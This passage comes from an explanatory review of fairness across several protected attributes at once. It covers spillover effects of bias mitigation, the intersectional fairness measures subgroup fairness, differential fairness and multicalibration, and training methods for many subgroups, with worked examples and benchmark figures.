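| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

All three models became more likely to pick a person when the question gave them no reason to. Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points). All three models improved on ambiguous questions about race, Llama by 11.6 points.

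Answer formatting complicates the comparison. The models were supposed to answer with a single letter, and before the training Mistral often didn't. After the training, it gave 4% to 11% more usable answers, depending on the attribute. The accuracy figures exclude unusable answers, so Mistral's before and after figures cover slightly different sets of questions. The training and test questions were also of the same type, and Paraschou and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate learning about fairness from learning the format. Some of the improvement on untargeted attributes may just come from practice at this kind of test.

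Formatting can't explain the decline on physical appearance, though. Mistral gave 30 more usable answers to the ambiguous questions after training, but its correct answers fell from about 672 to 612. Llama and Qwen gave usable answers to all 788 of these questions before and after training.

It's less clear that the models became more prejudiced about appearance, because accuracy doesn't show whether their wrong answers followed the stereotype or went against it. The models may have learned to give a definite answer whenever a question contained no sign of gender, which would raise accuracy on clear questions and lower it on ambiguous ones. That would still be a harmful side effect, since a model that guesses about people without evidence will treat some of them unfairly. The paper's significance figures may also be unreliable, because one of the p-values for Qwen is 1.611, and a p-value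 can't exceed 1.

### Side effects in generated pictures

In image generators, mitigation aimed at one attribute has sometimes made the pictures more diverse on another. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, steered the image generator SDXL away from a list of words while it drew. They targeted age in pictures of chief executives, race in pictures of firefighters and gender in pictures of nurses. Two people labelled 200 pictures of each kind from before the change and 200 from after it:

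| Pictures | Target | Women | White | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Age | 0.5% → 3.5% | 94.0% → 52.8% | 1.3% → 87.5% |
| Firefighters | Race | 1.3% → 0.5% | 88.5% → 11.3% | 68.5% → 26.5% |
| Nurses | Gender | 99.5% → 13.0% | 77.8% → 54.5% | 71.8% → 9.8% |

Targeting age bias made the chief executives much more racially diverse, and targeting gender bias did the same for the nurses. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the model's internal representations of these attributes are not independent.

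The list of words to avoid was meant to describe women, but it included "young female", so the method also steered away from youth. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the result for nurses. Age labels are also unreliable, since the two labelers agreed on age for only about half of the original pictures of chief executives.

The method also overshot its targets. Nurses went from almost all women to 87% men, and chief executives from mostly elderly to mostly young. A developer who wanted balance would have to weaken the steering, which might also shrink the helpful side effects. *Debias Anything* (2026) proposes a method for setting each group's share directly, but reports that changing how many people wore glasses still changed the balance of women and men.

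### When spillover helps and when it harms

Spillover is likely to help when two gaps have a common cause. The hiring model in the earlier example selects 60% of applicants under 50 and 20% of older ones. If 70% of race X and 30% of race Y are under 50, it selects 48% of race X and 32% of race Y. The whole race gap comes from age, so removing the age gap removes the race gap too.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) studied a model that writes reports on chest X-rays and found that mitigation aimed at one attribute sometimes improved the score on a second attribute more than mitigation aimed at the second did. One possible reason it gives is that the patients' ages differed by sex and race. When the researchers compared only patients who matched on the other attributes, each gap shrank most under the mitigation designed for it.

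A fault in the model can be a common cause as well. Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, studied software that detects abusive comments. Such software often treats a mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of abuse. They measured bias by adding up how far each group's error rates were from the overall rates:

| Mitigation aimed at | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias |
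|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Mitigation aimed at gender reduced religious bias about as much as mitigation aimed at religion did, probably because the model learned to rely less on mentions of any group. But that doesn't explain why gender and racial bias rose very slightly after mitigation aimed at religion. Mitigation for one attribute can therefore reduce bias on another without the reverse being true.

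Harm is more likely when a method closes a gap by changing outcomes for the wrong people. Ferrara describes a "debiasing paradox", in which correcting for one attribute leaves out people disadvantaged by a related one, and gives the example of women's pay and childcare. Suppose people who care for children earn 80 and others earn 100, and that three-quarters of women but only a quarter of men are carers. Women then earn 85 on average and men 95. Raising every woman's pay by 10 closes that gap. If there are as many women as men, it also narrows the average gap between carers and others from 20 to 15. But male carers still earn 80, while female carers now earn 90 and other women earn 110. Paying all carers 100 instead would have closed both gaps, because carers' lower pay caused them.

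A developer can't avoid the problem by correcting one attribute and then the next, because the second correction may undo the first. Reweighting for race, for instance, replaces the weights that had balanced the sexes. Cheng and colleagues found that the order of corrections also matters in word embeddings. They scored how far words for each group were from stereotyped words, so a higher score meant less bias. Correcting for race alone raised the race score from 0.892 to 0.925. When they corrected for gender first and race second, the race score ended at 0.892, the same as with no correction.

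Correcting several attributes together avoids this problem but can create others. *FairEnc* (2026) found that, in a model for detecting glaucoma, correcting attributes together left less gender and ethnicity bias than correcting each separately, but more race and language bias.

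## What does it mean to be fair across several attributes at once?

Correcting bias across several attributes together requires a measure that covers every subgroup. Researchers have proposed several, and which group a model treats worst can depend on the measure used. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still list subgroup fairness, differential fairness and multicalibration, which date from 2017 and 2018, as the representative approaches.

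To compare them, take a lender that receives equal numbers of applications from four subgroups and approves them at these rates:

| | White | Non-white | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Women | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% | 35% |

The simplest measure is the largest gap in approval rates between any two subgroups. Here it is 30 percentage points, between white men and non-white women. Approval rates of 90% and 60% would give the same gap, but one subgroup would then be only 1.5 times as likely to be approved as the other, compared with 2.5 times in the table.

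### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's distance from the overall approval rate by the group's share of the population. The score of a group $g$ is

$$P(g)\times\big|\,P(\hat{Y}=1)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid g)\,\big|$$

A model satisfies subgroup fairness at level $\gamma$ if no group on the auditor's list scores above $\gamma$. Non-white women are a quarter of the applicants, and the lender approves 20% of them compared with 35% of all applicants, so their score is 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.0375. White men get the same score, because the formula ignores whether a group's approval rate is above or below the overall rate.

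These numbers look small partly because the score cannot exceed 0.25. It reaches that maximum when a model approves everyone in one half of the population and nobody in the other half.

If the auditor's list also includes women as a whole, their score is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, the same as men's. This is higher than the score of any of the four subgroups, so women and men have the largest disparity by this measure, even though non-white women have the lowest approval rate. Kearns and colleagues also define a version of this measure for false positive rates.

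Němeček and colleagues show that another measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy, always picks out the same group. It compares a group's share of approved applicants with its share of refused applicants. Women are 36% of the lender's approved applicants and 58% of its refused applicants, a difference of 22 points. This equals the score of 0.05 divided by the product of the approval and refusal rates, 0.35 × 0.65. The difference in shares is easier to explain to a lender than the score, but both measures miss the same problems.

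### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, compare ratios instead. A model is differentially fair at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every outcome $y$ and every pair of subgroups $s$ and $s'$,

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(\hat{Y}=y\mid s)}{P(\hat{Y}=y\mid s')}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The smallest $\varepsilon$ that works is the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the table, the largest ratio of approval rates is 50/20 = 2.5, and the largest ratio of refusal rates is 80/50 = 1.6, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. Foulds and colleagues based the measure on an American guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of discrimination. A ratio of 80% corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.22, so this lender is far over that limit.

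Refusals sometimes matter more than approvals. A lender that approves 98% of one subgroup and 90% of another has an approval ratio of only 1.09, but it refuses the second subgroup five times as often, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1.61.

Foulds and colleagues prove that a model's $\varepsilon$ for any single attribute is never higher than its $\varepsilon$ for the subgroups. The approval rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for white and non-white women, so it lies between them. An auditor who has checked the smallest subgroups therefore doesn't have to check the larger groups separately. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the auditor checks 1,024 subgroups instead of 59,048 groups of all sizes. Subgroup fairness lacks this property, as the scores of 0.0375 and 0.05 show.

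The same paper also uses differential fairness to measure bias amplification, by subtracting the $\varepsilon$ of the training labels from the $\varepsilon$ of the predictions. An ordinary classifier trained on the COMPAS data raised $\varepsilon$ by 0.351, so the largest ratio between subgroups grew by about 42%. On the Adult income data, $\varepsilon$ rose by 0.210, and the ratio grew by about 23%. But the size-weighted score for the same income classifier was unchanged to three decimal places, possibly because the amplification was concentrated in small subgroups, which have little effect on that score.

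Foulds and colleagues call this version politically more conservative than plain differential fairness, because it accepts whatever disparity the data already contain.

### Tiny groups and noisy gaps

Weighting a fairness score by group size can hide very harsh treatment of a small minority. Foulds and colleagues imagine a model that gives the favourable prediction to 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. If the two groups are equally large, the size-weighted score is 0.175. If the minority is 1% of the population, the score falls to about 0.007, although the model treats the minority exactly as before. Differential fairness gives an $\varepsilon$ of 2.08 in both cases.

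*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that if an auditor accepts any score up to 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection. Its rate can't differ from the overall rate by more than 100 percentage points, so its score always stays below 0.01. In a system with two million applicants, that could leave nearly 20,000 people unprotected. Disadvantaged groups are also often underrepresented in data, so a group may look smaller to the auditor than it is.

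They also point out that weighting by a group's share of the data can discourage developers from collecting more of it. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of one group. If that group is 1% of the data, its score is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records until the group is 20% of the data, and overall accuracy stays the same, the score rises to 0.14. A higher score is worse, even though collecting more data is probably what would help the group most.

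Rates estimated from a handful of people are unreliable, so Kearns and colleagues chose the weighting to keep such estimates from deciding the result. Foulds and colleagues add that one could also defend it morally, since reducing unfairness to a large group helps more people. Both are reasonable grounds for deciding which problem to fix first, but much weaker grounds for certifying that a model is fair to everyone.

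Measures without the weighting have the opposite problem, because chance can produce large gaps between small subgroups. Suppose a lender approves 35% of applicants at random, and an auditor splits them into 1,024 subgroups of ten people each. By chance alone, about 14 subgroups will have no approvals, and about five will have at least eight. The auditor will see a gap of 80 points or more, and an infinite $\varepsilon$, even though the lender treats everyone alike. Ferrara argues that ordinary audits often report violations in small subgroups when the differences are only noise, and that their fixed thresholds can also miss real disparities in large groups.

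Foulds and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a small number $\alpha$ to each count. With two possible outcomes, the estimated approval rate of a subgroup is

$$\frac{\text{approved}+\alpha}{\text{applicants}+2\alpha}$$

This avoids infinite ratios, but the result depends heavily on $\alpha$ in small subgroups. For a subgroup with no approvals out of ten, the estimated approval rate is 8.3% if $\alpha$ is 1 and 1.0% if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Molina and Loiseau tested the method on samples of 2,000 people from US census data, with eight protected attributes. The estimated unfairness hardly changed when the true unfairness did, so an auditor would have learned very little from it.

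One could instead average over all the subgroups, so that no single noisy one decides the result. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much a person's combination of attributes reveals about the model's prediction. It is zero only when every subgroup receives each prediction at the same rate, so a gerrymandered model can't score zero. It also works when there are more than two possible outcomes. For the lender in the table, it is about 0.028, compared with 0.647 if the subgroup completely determined the decision.

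However, this average weights each subgroup by its size, so tiny groups again have little influence. For example, in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that Monnier and colleagues use, women not labelled "chubby" outnumber women with that label by hundreds to one. The average also doesn't show which subgroup the model treats badly.

Molina and Loiseau propose a compromise that allows disparities above a chosen $\varepsilon$ as long as they are rare enough. They argue that a model that discriminates against one person in a thousand is still fair to some extent, and that its owner might be able to compensate that person directly. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this allows severe discrimination against a few people, which is hard to reconcile with a measure meant to express equality. The compromise seems more defensible when the few people affected are scattered at random than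 when they all belong to the same minority.

### Multicalibration

The measures so far compare how often a model gives each subgroup a favourable decision. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced, instead requires that the model's probabilities be accurate for every subgroup in a large family. Let $x_i$ be the predicted probability for person $i$ and $p_i$ the true one. A model is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ (here a permitted error) if, for every group $S$ in the family and every predicted value $v$,

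$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i\in S,\; x_i=v\,]-v\,\big|\le\alpha$$

The model must be calibrated within every group in the family, not only overall. Calibration on a group $S$ is stricter than being right on average over $S$, because errors at one predicted value can't cancel errors at another. The full definition makes an exception for a small fraction of each group, since some predicted values apply to very few people.

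Suppose a bank's model gives all 100 applicants from some group a 50% chance of repaying, and 50 of them would repay. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group. But 50 of the applicants have steady jobs, and 45 of those would repay, compared with 5 of the other 50. If the bank lends only to people with at least a 60% chance, it refuses the whole group, including the 45 people with steady jobs who would repay. If the family of groups also includes "members of this group with steady jobs", the model must give those 50 people about a 90% chance, and the bank will lend to them.

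Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this kind of neglect. A company may work hardest on predictions for the groups from which it expects to earn most, and give everyone else a rough average. The remedy is to make the family of groups very large. It might include every group definable with four features, or every group a small decision tree can pick out, and the features don't have to be protected attributes. Each group must still exceed a minimum size, so multicalibration doesn't solve the problem of tiny groups either.

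Multicalibration also does not correct for existing inequalities. If 50% of white men and 20% of non-white women would repay a loan, a model that predicts those figures can be perfectly multicalibrated, whatever caused the difference. Foulds and colleagues therefore consider it a weaker standard from a civil rights perspective, though a suitable one where the harm comes from wrong predictions themselves. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues agree that multicalibration does not address unfair data, and that some situations may call for preferential treatment.

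Some researchers argue that equal error rates can be the wrong goal. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained, but the errors on dry days are larger in the first city, even though nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry. Similarly, the genetic disease Tay-Sachs is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and lowering their predicted risk to match other people's would only mislead them.

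Accurate probabilities can still lead to very unequal decisions once a lender applies a cut-off, as in the earlier 60/40 example, so anyone who uses multicalibration also has to check the decisions.

### What single-attribute results imply about subgroups

The largest gap between subgroups is at least as large as the gap on any single attribute. If a lender approves 45% of men and 25% of women, some subgroup of men must have an approval rate of at least 45% and some subgroup of women a rate of at most 25%, so the largest subgroup gap is at least 20 points.

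The maximum is much harder to pin down. Here is a second lender, again with four equally large subgroups:

| | White | Non-white | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Women | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% | 35% |

The figures for each sex and each race are the same as for the first lender, but the largest subgroup gap is 80 points instead of 30. If the subgroups are equal in size, these single-attribute figures can occur with any largest gap from 30 to 80 points.

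Molina and Loiseau's result about adding gaps doesn't remove this uncertainty. For the first lender, $\varepsilon$ is 0.588 for sex and 0.288 for race, which add up to 0.875 (before rounding). This is slightly below the true value for subgroups, 0.916. Sex and race are unrelated among all applicants but slightly related among those approved, which violates one of the conditions for the sum to be an upper bound. For the second lender the sum is also 0.875, but the true value is infinite because the lender approves no white women.

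The sum can also be too low when the attributes are related in the population. Foulds and colleagues give an example of university admissions:

| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 admitted | 234 of 270 admitted |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 admitted | 55 of 80 admitted |

Within each race, the university admits a larger share of gender A than of gender B, but overall it admits 78% of gender A and 83% of gender B. This happens because three-quarters of gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates. $\varepsilon$ is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, which add up to 1.10, but it is 1.51 for the subgroups defined by both gender and race. A check on gender alone would find only a small gap in favor of gender B, the reverse of the gap within each race.

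Molina and Loiseau also derived a limit that allows for related attributes. Take pairs of people at random from those who got the same decision, and compare the rates at which their subgroups get that decision. For at least a share $1-\delta$ of such pairs, the disparity is at most

$$\text{sum of single-attribute gaps}+\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

Here $s^*$ measures how closely the attributes are related, both in the population and among people with the same prediction. It is zero when they are unrelated. For the first lender it is only about 0.03, but with $\delta=0.1$ the extra term still adds 0.24, bringing the limit to about 1.12. That limit allows one subgroup's rate to be 3.1 times another's, although the largest true ratio is 2.5. It also covers only 90% of pairs, so the people left out could be the ones the model treats worst.

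On the census data, the plain sum was reasonably close to the true subgroup value on average, but the guaranteed limit was far above it. Molina and Loiseau admit that their bounds are not very effective. They got better estimates by merging closely related attributes into one where there was enough data. The sum is therefore useful as a rough guide when an auditor can't measure every subgroup, but it can't rule out gerrymandering.

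### The objection from intersectionality theory

Some scholars think these measures miss the point of intersectionality, a term from Crenshaw's legal work on Black women. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that researchers who use them study combinations of attributes when they should study combinations of oppression, such as racism and sexism. In face recognition, her example, splitting people by sex and skin colour reveals high error rates for Black women but does not explain them. Kong traces the errors to datasets made up mostly of white and male faces, which underpaid workers collected for companies that employed few Black women as developers.

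In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality and found the same narrow focus. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to equalising some measure across subgroups. Their discussions of power were mostly about the people who build AI systems, with little about the wider society. Thirty papers from one search are a small sample, and 19 of them may have had only one assessor. But the scoring was generous, since a paper counted as engaging with a theme if it addressed just one of several questions about it, even implicitly.

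This is fair criticism of anyone who treats a passed check as proof that a system is just, but the checks are still useful. *Gender Shades* reported little more than error rates for subgroups, and the companies it named went on to reduce their errors for darker-skinned women. A developer also has to know that a disparity exists before looking for its causes. Ovalle and colleagues state that they do not reject subgroup fairness outright, and Kong accepts that researchers will go on using categories such as race and gender, provided they examine how these relate to power.

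Kong also argues that subgroup measures face a dilemma. If they cover every possible attribute, the subgroups shrink to individuals, since thirty yes-or-no attributes already define over a billion subgroups. If they cover fewer, somebody has to decide which groups count, which repeats the arbitrary choice that made gerrymandering possible. Excluding groups because they are small is especially problematic, because discrimination may be the reason they are small.

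Some groups don't appear in the data. Kong describes airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female" for each passenger. Nonbinary passengers can trigger false alarms whichever button the operator presses, but no audit of the machine's records could find this, because the records have no nonbinary category.

The obvious choice is to check the attributes that the law protects. Kong objects that the legal list changes, since sexual orientation and gender identity are fairly recent additions. She is right that no list is final, but checking an incomplete list can still reveal real harm. Němeček and colleagues take roughly this position. They concede that ignoring small groups is a serious weakness of the technical approach, but still see value in checking every subgroup that has enough data.

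Kong's most interesting objection is that equal rates may not be fair. She imagines a philosophy department that receives applications from 30 white men and 3 Black women and admits a third of each group, 10 men and 1 woman. The rates are equal, but by a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States. Kong suggests that the department may need to admit two or even all three of the women. Doing so would make the department less fair as measured by differential fairness. $\varepsilon$ is zero when the rates are equal, but it rises to 0.69 if the department admits two of the three women, the same value as if the department favoured the men to the same degree.

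Foulds and colleagues agree with part of this. They don't think differences in measured merit between groups should simply be accepted, since poverty and racism affect how well people do. They conclude that equal rates are usually the right target. Kong thinks equal rates may not be enough to undo the effects of past exclusion. No formula can settle this disagreement, because it is about what a department owes the people its field has kept out.

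Himmelreich and colleagues suggest a different standard, under which every group must get enough of some good, such as accurate predictions, instead of the same amount as others. Suppose the minimum approval rate for the first lender is 25%. Only non-white women fall below it. The lender could bring every measure of equality to its ideal value by cutting the approval rates of all four subgroups to 20%, but this standard would count that as worse. The standard would also allow the philosophy department to favour Black women, as long as white men stayed above the minimum. But someone has to choose the minimum, and the standard works better for accuracy, which a developer can improve for everyone, than for a fixed number of places.

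## How are models trained to be fair to many groups, and does it work?

Training can narrow the gaps between many subgroups at once, often with only a small loss of accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the method and the data. The main methods reweight the training examples, penalise unfairness to the worst-treated subgroup, correct the model's probabilities, or minimise the error of the worst-served group.

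### Reweighting every combination

Reweighting removes the link between group and label from the training data without changing any record. Each combination of a subgroup $g$ and a label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Suppose a subgroup is 10% of the data and 30% of all labels are favourable. If group and label were unrelated, 3% of people would be subgroup members with a favourable label. If only 1% are, each of them gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.01 = 3. Subgroup members with an unfavourable label are 9% of the data instead of the expected 7%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.07 / 0.09 ≈ 0.78. In the weighted data, 30% of the subgroup's labels are favourable, as in every other subgroup.

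The weights have to account for combinations of attributes. Suppose women and men of races X and Y form four equally large subgroups. In race X, 20% of women and 80% of men have favourable labels, and in race Y, 80% of women and 20% of men do. Half the labels are favourable for each race and each sex, so reweighting for race alone or sex alone gives everyone a weight of 1 and changes nothing. Joint reweighting gives people of race X with favourable labels a weight of 2.5 if they are women and 0.625 if they are men.

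Reweighting takes little computation and works with almost any kind of model, but it works poorly for rare combinations. If a dataset should contain 60 people with some combination but contains only two, each gets a weight of 30, and the model depends heavily on those two people. If it contains none, there are no examples to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues found that weights also lose their effect in large networks that fit every training example.

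### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between two algorithms. The learner looks for an accurate model, and the auditor looks for the subgroup that the model treats most unfairly. In the version they tested, fairness means equal false positive rates, and the game goes as follows:

1. The learner trains an ordinary model.
2. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest gap from the overall false positive rate, weighted by the subgroup's size.
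3. The learner trains a new model, with a penalty for unfairness to the subgroups found so far.
4. The auditor searches again, judging the average of all the models so far, and the two algorithms repeat these steps.

The penalty changes how much each mistake counts in training. Suppose a subgroup contains a share $s$ of the people with unfavourable labels, and its false positive rate is too high. With a penalty of $\lambda$, a false positive has a weight of $1+\lambda(1-s)$ inside the subgroup and $1-\lambda s$ outside it. If $s$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 2, the weights are 2.8 and 0.8, so the next model will produce fewer false positives inside the subgroup and more outside it. The penalty depends on how often the auditor has picked the subgroup. In Kearns and colleagues' experiments, the maximum penalty was 10, so a subgroup picked in a fifth of the rounds had a penalty of 2.

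The final product is the whole collection of models, and a randomly chosen one makes each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different decisions, which a lender might find hard to defend.

The weak point is the auditor's search for the worst-treated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no fast method is expected to solve every time. Their proof that the game reaches the best fair model assumes the auditor always finds that subgroup. In practice, they used linear regression for the search, which is fast but can miss subgroups.

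The results were still good on some data. On one dataset, where the model predicts which American communities have high rates of violent crime, the game cut the largest size-weighted gap from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup containing 10% of the relevant communities, that means the gap fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%. Kearns and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as mild, though the model made a third more mistakes.

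They also checked the auditor by brute force, using 400 subgroups defined by the shares of white and Black residents. The largest gap fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 over about 1,300 rounds, but the bias changed direction along the way. At first the model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often. By round 7 it wrongly labelled mostly Black communities more often, and by round 13 the bias had flipped back. Stopping early could therefore have reversed the bias instead of removing it. On the Adult income data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds.

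### Exact search and a single penalty

Němeček and colleagues replace the auditor's guess with mixed-integer optimisation, which solves problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or 0 for whether an attribute is part of a subgroup's definition. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no subgroup is treated worse than the one it found. On Californian census data, it found more unfairness than the older auditor, even when limited to five minutes. The older auditor could therefore pass a model less fair than the chosen limit allows.

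The training method uses the same search. The solver fits a model, finds its worst-treated subgroup and, if the unfairness exceeds the limit, adds a rule limiting unfairness to that subgroup and fits the model again. One dataset had about 56 million possible subgroups, but rules for about ten of them were enough on average. Accuracy usually fell only modestly. On new data, the unfairness was slightly above the limit, mostly by less than half of the limit. These were linear models trained on 10,000 records with four hours of computing each, so the method is far from ready for large neural networks. Its unfairness measure also gives small groups little weight, so they remain poorly protected.

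Monnier and colleagues avoid the search altogether by adding one penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss}+\eta\times I(A;\hat{Y})$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between a person's combination of protected attributes $A$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training calculates $I$ on each small batch of data, so every batch needs enough members of every subgroup.

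On the Adult data, with eight subgroups defined by sex, race and relationship status, a fairly weak penalty brought every gap in selection rates within 20 percentage points. This limit is generous, since a model that selects 30% of one subgroup and 11% of another would pass. Equalising true positive rates required a much stronger penalty, partly because only about a quarter of the people in the data have the favourable label.

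A strong penalty also hurts a model's predictions more than it appears to. In a test with 20 subgroups, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8% as the sum of the gaps between each subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate fell from 1.10 to 0.19. But a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, so the penalty removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over that baseline. Choosing the wrong goal can also do harm. When Monnier and colleagues trained for equal accuracy across subgroups, some gaps in true positive rates widened.

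### Correcting probabilities until none is off

Multicalibration can start from any trained model that predicts probabilities. For each listed group and each level of predicted probability, an algorithm compares the average prediction with how often the outcome happened. If the two differ by more than the permitted error, it shifts those predictions by the difference. A shift that corrects predictions for women may introduce errors in those for older people, so the algorithm rechecks the groups until every difference is within the permitted error.

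The bank in the earlier example gave each of 100 applicants a 50% chance of repaying. Of the 50 with steady jobs, 45 would repay, so the algorithm raises the probability for everyone in that group by 40 points to 90%. Only 5 of the other 50 would repay, so it lowers their group's probability by 40 points to 10%. The average squared error across all applicants falls from 0.25 to 0.17 after the first change and to 0.09 after the second.

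The process must end because each correction to a group of reasonable size lowers the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero. Shifting the predictions for a share $p$ of people by the full difference $\Delta$ lowers the error by $p\Delta^2$, here 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that multicalibration need not increase the expected loss, provided the developer accepts a more complicated model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a multicalibrated model needs to be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

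*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that a developer has to save the corrections and apply them in the same order to score new applicants. The corrections come from a limited sample, so those for small groups may reflect chance. When the list of groups is very long, finding one with inaccurate predictions is also a hard search problem, much like the one the auditor faces.

### Training for the worst-served group

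Worst-group training, also called minimax fairness, changes the goal from the lowest average error to the lowest error in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

According to *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022), the usual procedure alternates between giving more weight to groups with high error and retraining the model with the new weights.

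In the earlier example with 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, ordinary training selected a lopsided rule that got 2% of A and 32% of B wrong over an even rule that got 6% of each wrong. Worst-group training selects the even rule because its highest group error is 6% instead of 32%. This takes only a small change in the weights, since the even rule has the lower weighted error once group B's weight rises from 10% to just over 13%.

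The method has trouble when one group is impossible to predict. If a group's labels were coin tosses, its error would be about 50% whatever the model did, and any model with lower errors on the other groups would count as optimal. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore adds a second step, which is to choose, from the models with the lowest possible worst group error, the one with the lowest second-worst group error.

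*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, describes cases in which worst-group training finds solutions indistinguishable from those of ordinary training, because ordinary training has already minimised the largest loss. A large network that makes no errors on its training data is a likely example, because its training error is zero for every group.

### Eleven methods with two attributes

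Chen and colleagues tested their eleven mitigation methods on two attributes together as well as on one at a time. They tested each method on 60 combinations of dataset, model and fairness measure. A method succeeded if it narrowed the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups.

| Method | Succeeded | Succeeded with a large effect | Average change in SPD gap (points) | F1-score, one attribute | F1-score, two attributes |
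|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 98.3% | 71.7% | −4.1 | −1.0% | −2.9% |
| FairMask | 93.3% | 68.3% | −3.4 | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Reweighting | 90.0% | 68.3% | −3.0 | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Equalized Odds Processing | 85.0% | 51.7% | −3.8 | −2.8% | −2.1% |
| Prejudice Remover | 75.0% | 53.3% | −5.6 | −3.4% | −10.4% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 68.3% | 43.3% | −2.6 | −2.0% | −3.6% |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | 61.7% | 43.3% | −0.6 | −4.6% | −2.2% |
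| Fair-SMOTE | 56.7% | 38.3% | −0.4 | +1.8% | +1.5% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 36.7% | 31.7% | −0.4 | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 28.3% | 16.7% | +19.2 | +0.3% | −1.4% |
| Reject Option Classification | 6.7% | 0.0% | +10.4 | +1.3% | +1.7% |

MAAT almost always helped, while Reject Option Classification almost always did harm. Even the successful methods left most of the gap in selection rates in place, with MAAT reducing it by 29% on average and reweighting by 20%.

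Mitigating bias for two protected attributes instead of one hardly changed the average loss in accuracy, which rose from 2.1% to 2.4%. The loss in F1-score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

The F1-score is useful when one label is rare. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of real positives that it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

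Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the positive label. One model flags 150 people as positive and is right about 100 of them, so its precision is 67%, its recall is 50% and its F1-score is 0.57. A second model flags only 50 people, all correctly, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 25% and its F1-score is 0.40. Both models make 150 mistakes, so they have the same accuracy, 85%, despite their different F1-scores. Chen and colleagues calculate the F1-score for each of the two labels and average them.

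Prejudice Remover causes about 70% of the increase. Without it, the average loss would grow from about 0.6% to 0.9% instead of doubling. Reweighting caused practically no loss with either one attribute or two, which makes it a sensible first choice.

Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a crude alternative that replaces more and more of the model's predictions with the most common label. This narrows gaps between groups by giving more people the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. Across the measures of fairness and performance, the methods beat this alternative in only 52.4% of cases on average, though MAAT, FairMask and reweighting did so in 77% to 81%. In 18.4% of cases, mitigation made both fairness and performance worse.

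These tests had only four subgroups each, so they say little about models that must be fair to hundreds.

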